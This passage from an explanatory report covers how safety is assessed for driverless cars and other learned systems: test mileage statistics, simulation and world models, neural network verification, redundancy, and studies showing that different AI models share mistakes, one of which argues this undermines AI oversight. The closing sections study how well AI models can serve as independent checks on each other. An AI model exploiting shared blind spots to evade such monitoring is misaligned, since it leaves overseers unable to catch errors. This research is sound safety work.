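| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
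|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts with even odds that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs almost exactly the 275 million miles of the classical rule. An assessor who starts 90 percent sure needs far fewer, but that is a bold position, and others may reasonably ask what justifies it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. A car that depends on one large network for everything has no such subsystem, so its makers would struggle to justify the 90 percent.

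Under this method, a failure also greatly increases the testing required. If the car in the example caused one death, the assessor would need about 1.56 billion miles in total by Zhao and colleagues' formula, more than three times the classical figure for one death. The assessor's stated beliefs allow a good car to have a death rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which the researchers took as the best that tyres, engines and other hardware permit. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so under the worst prior, the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. An assessor with good reasons to rule out such low rates could regain confidence after fewer miles.

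For less demanding uses, the test distances are practical. Suppose a farm vehicle has a target of one failure in 10,000 miles, and its operator needs to show fewer than one in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the vehicle meets its target needs about 830 failure-free miles, while the zero-failure rule requires about 3,000.

### Evidence from before a change

These calculations apply to one version of a car in one set of conditions, and driverless-car companies change both. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 55 million miles in a month, so a developer who updated the software every month would never accumulate 275 million miles on one version.

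Zhao and colleagues extended their example to this problem. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, the company needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor began the first assessment with 90 percent confidence that the car met its target, but has only a comparison between the cities for the second. The same calculation applies to a new software version in the same city.

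A very long record in the first city can even increase the testing needed in the second. If the car drives an enormous distance in the first city without a death, the explanation under the worst prior is that this city is exceptionally safe. An assessor who doesn't believe this explanation would have to find evidence against it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season. In its example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations, such as poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving. The researchers treat this difference as a reason to be 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. They find that failure-free winter driving adds to confidence in the summer claim, but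 the benefit levels off.

The size of the benefit is doubtful because the published figures seem too high for the stated assumptions. With no winter evidence and 200 failure-free situations in summer, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Its assumptions permit a prior with an 80 percent chance that the car fails once in 10,000 situations and a 20 percent chance that it fails just over once in 1,000. That prior gives a confidence of only 0.83, and a conservative method should not report more confidence than the worst permitted prior gives. The paper leaves out the proof, so the source of the difference is hard to trace.

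Counting difficult situations is also not enough to justify the belief that summer is no worse. Summer might bring less rain but more cyclists, so a car that handles rain well but cyclists badly would be more dangerous in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Comparing a car before and after an update is harder, because retraining can change how a network responds to any input, as it did when Ma and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples.

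*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how the quality of the records affects an assessment. It considers a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail can affect the assessment only if the log contains a failure. In one example, after a single failure, an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it.

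The reason is similar to what happens after a death in the driving example. An assessor may believe that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, even if it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. One missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure, and not which kind, cannot draw that conclusion and may become confident again too soon. If the assessor's initial beliefs are weaker and don't rule out a good monitor that never makes one of the two mistakes, no amount of further success restores confidence.

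Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the others. Real driving includes easy stretches, such as an hour of light traffic on a dry road, when even a poor monitor may make no mistakes. In their example, an assessor with some doubt about independence at first becomes more confident as successes accumulate. Confidence eventually falls, because a long run of easy conditions becomes a better explanation for the record than a reliable monitor. They say their results hold only between major software updates or changes in driving conditions, unless an assessor extends the model to cover such changes.

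### Ways to reduce the mileage

According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, Kalra and Paddock's report recommended supplementing road tests with simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies. Most of these methods benefit directly from cheaper computing.

In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars in easy conditions and adds cars as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad call one version "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe driving supports a conservative prediction about the next. A company with no other evidence would have to keep the stages short. Under the 1993 formula, after a million miles without a death, it would have a 90 percent chance of driving another 111,000 without one. At those odds per stage, it would need 54 stages to reach 275 million miles, and its chance of completing them all without a death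 would be about 1 in 275. Staging limits how many people an unsafe car can hurt before the company stops it, but the company still needs strong evidence from other sources to expect to reach 275 million miles without a death.

Scenario testing concentrates on situations that could cause harm, such as a car cutting in or a child running into the road. Multiplying how often each kind of situation occurs by how often the car fails in it, then adding up the results, gives the overall failure rate. If one kind occurs once in 100,000 miles and the developer allows it to contribute one death per billion miles, the car may fail fatally in at most one in 10,000 of those situations. Showing this takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which at 20 seconds each is about a week of simulated driving. The runs have to vary as real situations do, because repeating the same run 30,000 times adds almost no evidence.

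The sum leaves out any situation the developer did not list. If unlisted dangers arise once every 10 million miles and the car fails fatally in a tenth of them, they add one death per 100 million miles, almost as many as human drivers cause in total. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical methods to decide when to stop scenario testing, estimate the remaining risk and judge how far to trust the simulation.

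Importance sampling estimates how often rare events happen by making them common in a simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once in 100,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in one of every 1,000 such cases, which makes one collision per 100 million miles. An ordinary simulation would need 10 billion miles to produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The developer can instead make a pedestrian step out in every simulated mile, which produces about 100 collisions in 100,000 miles, and count each as 1/100,000 of a collision. The estimate is still one per 100 million miles, but it takes 100,000 times less computing.

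More generally, the developer multiplies each simulated failure by

probability of the situation on real roads ÷ probability of the situation in the simulation

Developers often don't know in advance which situations to make common. The cross-entropy method finds them in rounds, each simulating more situations like those that led to failures in the round before. Neither technique corrects a wrong estimate of real-world frequency. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer thinks, the true collision rate is double the estimate, however many simulations the developer runs. The estimate also leaves out any danger that the simulator can't produce.

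### What a simulated mile is worth

Computers can now run the volume of testing that seemed absurd in 1993. If 1,000 computers each simulated flight at 1,000 times real speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, compared with about 20 million driven on public roads. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, 10 billion without a death would support claiming a death rate about 36 times lower than that of human drivers.

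Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that faster testing shifts doubt to the test harness, which feeds inputs to the system, and the test oracle, which decides whether each response was correct. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a simulator leaves out a danger serious enough to put the car over its limit. Failure-free simulated miles cannot reduce that 5 percent, however many there are, because the car would pass just as easily if the danger were missing. Without evidence about the simulator itself, the assessor's confidence that the car is within its limit cannot rise above 95 percent.

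Some of that evidence is easy to collect. Engineers can compare simulated braking distances with measurements on wet and dry roads, and check whether the car's network detects the same objects in simulated camera images as in real ones. They can reconstruct a recorded drive in simulation and see whether the simulated car makes the same decisions. A more demanding check is to use the simulator to predict how often the car will brake hard or nearly hit something on a new route, and then drive the route. If near misses occur once every 1,000 miles, 100,000 miles of driving provides about 100, enough for a useful comparison.

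None of these checks directly confirms the predicted death rate. A simulator may get the number of near misses right but be wrong about how many become fatal crashes. Checking the death rate on real roads would take as many miles as the developer hoped to save. Developers therefore have to argue that the simulator's parts are accurate and that nothing important is missing, and the second claim is much harder to support.

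Learned world models make this harder in some ways. A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop, often by generating future camera images. It can create traffic that would take engineers a long time to program, and more compute can make its output more realistic. But like other learned components, it may be least reliable in rare situations. A pedestrian might pass behind a van and never reappear. Simulated drivers might make room for the car more often than real ones would, because the recordings contain mostly ordinary, cooperative traffic. Small errors can also grow as the model builds each prediction on the last.

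A search for situations in which the car crashes may turn up these errors, such as a lorry that the world model puts on the road from nowhere. Engineers have to separate such cases from real faults in the car, and they can recognise many of them by watching the simulation. But when an error prevents a crash that should have happened, there is no crash for them to review.

The worst case is a world model with the same gaps as the driving model it tests. If both learned from one company's recordings and those contain no overturned lorries, the driving model will never train on one and the simulator may never produce one. The car could then pass billions of simulated miles and still have the fault. Training the two models on separate recordings would reduce the overlap, and engineers could check the world model against rare incidents held back from training. However, each model would then learn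 from fewer examples of rare situations, where extra examples would help most.

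## Mathematical proof of neural network behaviour

Road tests and simulations don't show how a network would respond to an input that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can show that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set, even an infinite one. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel, and the property might be that the network classifies the image as a stop sign. A program called a verifier tries to prove the claim or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set for which the property fails, but it may run out of time before doing either.

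Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula with known parameters. A verifier only needs to calculate what the formula can output, even if nobody understands why it works.

### A network with two neurons

A network's basic units, called neurons, each add up their inputs with certain weights and apply a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Take a network whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and whose output is

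*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Suppose *y* must stay below 0.3. It always does, because *y* is the distance between the two inputs, which is at most 0.2.

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and *y* lies between 0 and 0.4. The claim is true, but this method can't prove it because it treats the neurons as independent, when only one of them can be above zero at a time.

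Branch and bound solves the problem by splitting it into cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second neuron outputs zero. If *x*₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs zero. In both cases *y* is at most 0.2, and together they cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Better bounds can make some splits unnecessary. Linear bound propagation, which the best current verifiers use, encloses each neuron's output between sloping lines. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) is never above 0.5*z* + 0.1. Adding the upper lines for this network's two neurons cancels the inputs and leaves exactly 0.2, which proves the claim without splitting. But if the second neuron is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) instead, the lines give an upper bound of 0.3, although the true maximum is still 0.2. A verifier has to split on both neurons to prove that *y* stays below 0.25 in the changed network.

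Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of them, because many neurons stay on or off across the whole input set and a good bound can settle many cases at once. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that calculating a network's exact accuracy under small changes to its inputs is NP-hard, a class of problems with no known fast general solution. In the worst case, doubling the computing power lets a verifier handle one more undecided neuron, and a thousandfold increase lets it handle ten more.

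### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test of these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. In a prototype, 45 small networks choose turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One possible safety property is that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on.

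*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and tested it on ACAS Xu. The verifier extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the method lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to, and often it doesn't have to. The original checks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

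Today's verifiers can check ACAS Xu easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The competition's winner needed about two seconds for many of them. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47. A failure is also useful, because the verifier gives engineers the exact situation in which the network violates the property.

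### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 24. The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, a university-built verifier called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

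| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Proved by winner | Disproved by winner | Unsolved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
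| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall score of 94 percent depends on which problems were included. Almost a third were sentence classification problems, which used tiny networks. The competing teams also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the winning team had proposed seven of them. But the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the easiest cases, so the verifiers would probably solve a larger share of ordinary images.

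The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change, but others allowed all 150,528 colour values to change. The winner failed on 77 of 200 problems for transformers, the design behind most language models, even though these networks were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Difficulty depends on how many neurons could be either active or inactive across the input set, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

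VGG-16 is slightly larger than the biggest model in Waymo's scaling study, so verifiers can already prove some properties of networks of a size that driving researchers use. Verifying a perception system under realistic changes is much harder. The competition's object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector on 52-by-52-pixel images, while a high-definition camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels. Each of the benchmark's 72 properties requires that at least one of the network's boxes still identify the object after any small change to the image. The winner proved 66 of them.

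Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One benchmark includes six networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, the one that was easier to verify classifies 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that it classifies 66.0 percent correctly even if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A wider version of the network classifies 85.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly, but its proven accuracy was only 60.3 percent. The wider network may be just as robust, since the verifier ran out of time on 14 percent of its images, compared with 7 percent for the narrower one. When the permitted change rose to 8 steps, proven accuracy was about 35 percent for networks of both widths.

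Verifiers can be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the competition's winner reported 123. The competition rejects a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems where they could find one. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score deserves some doubt. Even the winner made one mistake, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output its proofs in a form that other programs can check.

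A correct proof may also not apply exactly to the network in a product. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary of a property can pass in one calculation and fail in another. Compressing the network changes it much more than rounding does. The competition's new format for writing properties can describe several networks at once, which would let a developer state that a compressed network must agree with the original to within some margin, though a verifier would still have to prove that it does.

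### Randomised smoothing

Some networks are hard to verify because the verifier has to track the effect of every permitted change through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing how the classifier decides. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original input hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

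Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the majority can withstand. In the form that Prach and Lampert give, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

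Suppose σ is 0.5. If the network gives one answer for 90 percent of noisy copies and a second answer for the other 10 percent, *R* is 0.64. If the split is 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, *R* is 1.55. Making the second answer a hundred times rarer therefore makes the protected region only about 2.4 times as wide.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 copies must all get the same answer to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one copy in 1,000 would get a different one. A car that did this for ten frames a second would have to run its network about 30,000 times a second. Reducing the chance of a wrong certificate from one in 20 to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many copies.

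The method does not depend on the network's inner workings, so it applies to models of any size. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because noisy images are harder to classify. More noise can widen the protected region but also causes more errors. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was correct, with a certificate for changes of up to 0.5, on 49 percent of test images. The ordinary network described by Tan and Le that year classified 84.3 percent correctly, without a certificate. A change of 0.5 is also small. Spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image alters each value by about a third of one brightness step.

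*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) adds that the usual noise protects equally against changes in every direction, so researchers have tried other kinds that give the protected region a different shape. A region that more closely fits the changes that occur in camera images would be more useful, but researchers would first have to describe those changes mathematically.

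### Why robust networks need more data

A third approach builds the guarantee into the network. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network, as Prach and Lampert call it, can never change by more than the input does. If the top answer's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than √2 times the size of the permitted change to the input, no change of that size or smaller can alter the answer. Checking this takes a single run of the network. These networks are still much less accurate than researchers would like, even on simple images.

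Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is a lack of data, and they prove that the shortage can be extreme. In their example, an arbitrary rule determines the correct label from a list of clearly visible features, and one very faint feature also reveals the label. An ordinary network can learn to read the faint feature and score 100 percent. A robust network can't rely on that feature, because a tiny change erases it, so it has to learn the arbitrary rule. With 26 visible features, there are 67 million combinations, so a million training examples cover at most 1.5 percent of them, and the network can only guess on the rest.

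Real images are not this difficult, but the researchers found that more training data reliably improved robustness on three standard image sets. They also found faint patterns in CIFAR-10 photographs that ordinary networks can use but robust ones cannot. More data can therefore help with provable robustness, although the amount required may grow much faster than for ordinary accuracy.

### The specification gap

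The proofs about images described so far concern small changes to a picture that someone has already labelled. Suppose a verifier proves that a network will answer "pedestrian" for every image within two brightness steps of a certain photograph. The proof doesn't show that the network would recognise the same person one step further along the pavement, which would change many pixels by large amounts. It also doesn't show that the photograph contains a pedestrian, because if the network mistook the person for a lamp post, a verifier could equally prove that it answers "lamp post" for every image in that range.

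To prove that the network answers "pedestrian" whenever a pedestrian is in view, an engineer would have to state that condition in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. Such a definition would itself detect pedestrians, making the network unnecessary. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are physical quantities, so a property can refer directly to the positions of two aircraft.

Some of the competition's benchmarks are meant to narrow the gap. One tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. In another benchmark, a learned image generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the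 property to prove is that the estimate is close to the distance requested. This property is much nearer to what a driver cares about, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

Slides published by the Topos Institute in 2025 divide the proof for a complete system into three parts. The first shows that the system is safe if its learned component has a certain real-world property, such as estimating a distance correctly. The second connects that property to a requirement on the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and the third proves that the network meets this requirement. Existing proof software suits the first part, and competition verifiers handle the third for some networks. When the input comes from a camera, the specification gap is in the second part.

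### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot prove the safety of safety-critical systems with learned components. They say verification already has trouble with conventional programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. They also think a perfect network is unrealistic because failures are too easy to find.

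They instead propose a guarantee about the probability of failure. They weight each wrong answer by how often its input occurs in use, which gives the probability of failure on demand used in IEC 61508. Engineers would first analyse and test the whole system, then examine the learned component in detail, and combine the statistical results from both levels. This aim is more realistic, but it raises the same problems as in the previous section: estimating how often each kind of input occurs and running enough tests.

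A proof that covers part of the operational domain can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a system's failure rate must be below one in 10,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone takes 30,000 tests without a failure. If engineers prove that the system never fails in conditions that make up 90 percent of demands, the allowed failure rate in the other conditions is ten times higher, so 3,000 tests without a failure in those conditions are enough.

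*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence in this way. Its main example is a simplified emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a learned component with no guarantee. The system takes the middle of the three readings.

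Suppose the true distance is 30 metres, the radar reads 29.6 and the laser reads 30.3. If the camera reads 80, the middle value is 30.3, and if it reads 5, the middle value is 29.6. Whatever the camera's network outputs, the middle value lies within the range of the two accurate readings. Engineers can therefore prove that the resulting distance is accurate whenever the radar and laser makers' guarantees both apply, and use their simulated tests for narrow vehicles and bad weather.

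Each part of the system has a contract that states what it must do if certain assumptions hold. The distance sensors must be accurate to within a set error, the controller must brake fully below a danger threshold, and the brakes must slow the car by a given amount. Engineers support each contract with a test, a stated assumption or a formal proof in Lean 4, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. The tool combines the contracts into a probability that the whole system is safe and records the evidence behind it. For the same amount of computing, this method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system, for both the braking system and a drone. It could also reduce retesting after an update, because engineers only have to replace the evidence for the changed part.

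The proof does not depend on the camera, so it provides no evidence about the camera's network. In rain or behind a motorcycle, where the network might matter most, the guarantee still depends on simulation. It also depends on the sensor makers' promises and on a program that describes how often each driving condition occurs. Vin and colleagues make these assumptions explicit, which helps a regulator question them, but the tool can't show that they are true.

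### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proof, covering all of an AI system's effects on its surroundings. The approach requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, a statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability stays below a limit.

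The main objection is that nobody can prove a world model accurate. A proof that a car will never hit a pedestrian needs assumptions about how well tyres grip, how fast people run and how a street scene turns into a camera image. Only observation can support these assumptions, and some will be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. A proof can't remove this uncertainty, and simulated testing has the same limitation because driving without failure in a simulator doesn't show that the simulator is accurate.

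Supporters can reply that a world model only has to be cautious. It can allow for every movement a pedestrian could make, such as running in any direction at up to 13 metres per second (faster than any sprinter), instead of predicting where the pedestrian will go. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people test them one by one. While the system is running, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch to a verified fallback controller if the two no longer match.

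The reply is convincing where a system remains useful under cautious assumptions, as may be true for aircraft that keep far apart, but it is less convincing for cars on a city street. A sprinter standing two metres from a car's path could enter it in about 0.15 seconds, so a car that had to rule out every such collision would pass people at walking pace. A less cautious model of pedestrians would let the car go faster, but would need evidence about how they behave. The reply also leaves the specification gap open, because nobody has a cautious mathematical description of every image that a pedestrian could produce.

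### Proofs written by AI

AI systems are getting better at writing proofs, which could reduce the work all these methods require. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark said that AI succeeded in writing programs with proofs of correctness 27 percent of the time in Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, a language designed for verification. He expected the figures to rise quickly. For a system like the emergency brake, AI could write the proofs about the controller and the combination of sensors, which would otherwise take specialists a lot of time.

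Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls writing the specification one of the toughest parts of software engineering and one of two overwhelming obstacles to programming with AI. A program proved to meet an incomplete specification can still be unsafe, as with the brake controller whose requirements left out ice.

The main limit on proofs about neural networks is the number of cases, rather than the effort of writing the proofs, which verifiers already produce automatically. The 2026 competition gives some evidence of what AI can add. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It finished second, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers. AI therefore made it much easier to build a verifier close to the state of the art. But vibecheck mostly combined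 known techniques, and on the benchmark of deliberately difficult image classifiers it solved 33 of 60 problems, compared with the winner's 38.

AI might still extend the range of practical proofs by discovering better bounds or better ways to choose which neurons to split, but the worst case would remain exponential. According to the slides from the Topos Institute, networks have no meaningful parts, so it is hard to break a long proof into steps the way a mathematician would use a program's functions to do so.

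Tegmark suggested that people don't have to deploy powerful networks directly. A network could instead write an ordinary program for the task, along with a proof, and engineers would install only the program. This could avoid the scale problem for controllers and other tasks with clear rules. Perception is harder. Bensalem and colleagues say a main reason for using machine learning is that some functions are impossible to program. Cars will still need a network to find pedestrians unless AI can write a program that recognises them and someone can specify what that program should do.

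## Backup systems, monitors and independent failures

If engineers cannot show by proof or testing that a pedestrian detector fails rarely enough, they can still try to build a system that stays safe when the detector fails. A backup might be a second channel that does the same job, a simple controller that can take over, or a person. It helps only if it works in the situations where the detector doesn't.

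### The arithmetic of redundancy

A machine might have two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each might fail once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million demands.

In practice, one cause can defeat both channels at once, such as a flood, a faulty shared power supply or a mistake in a specification that both designers followed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *p* is each channel's failure probability and β is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, then

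joint failure probability ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β at 5 percent, the result is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the figure for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, which changes how much the usual improvements help.

| Design | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures with common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, β = 5% | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three channels, β = 5% | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
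| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, β = 5% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, β = 0.5% | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

If a common cause makes every channel fail, adding a third channel provides almost no extra protection. Removing nine-tenths of the common causes improves the system's reliability as much as making both channels ten times more reliable.

Channels that share no parts can also fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 is hard, and that each channel fails on 10 percent of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 demands on average. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, the channels fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often as multiplying the averages would suggest.

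### Separately written programs

Engineers hoped to avoid shared software mistakes through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed the required 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases.

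Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different programmers get them wrong in the same way. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

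Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. They had originally said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

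Developers also cannot easily show that their own programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. By the zero-failure rule, showing that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure. The developer would need the same test even without knowing anything about the separate channels.

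Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They generated 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

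Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.3, judging by the programs' individual failure rates. Choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting, since none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

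### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Channels that use models from competing companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

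Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and adjusted for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

Part of the trend may come from the questions, because as models improve, more of their remaining mistakes may be on questions with one tempting wrong answer, which even unrelated models would tend to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that any measure of agreement has to account for how attractive each wrong answer is. Both 2025 studies calculated chance agreement as if all wrong answers were equally attractive. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity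 on harder questions, which counts against this explanation. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models appear to share errors, but they were not the main source of shared error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates.

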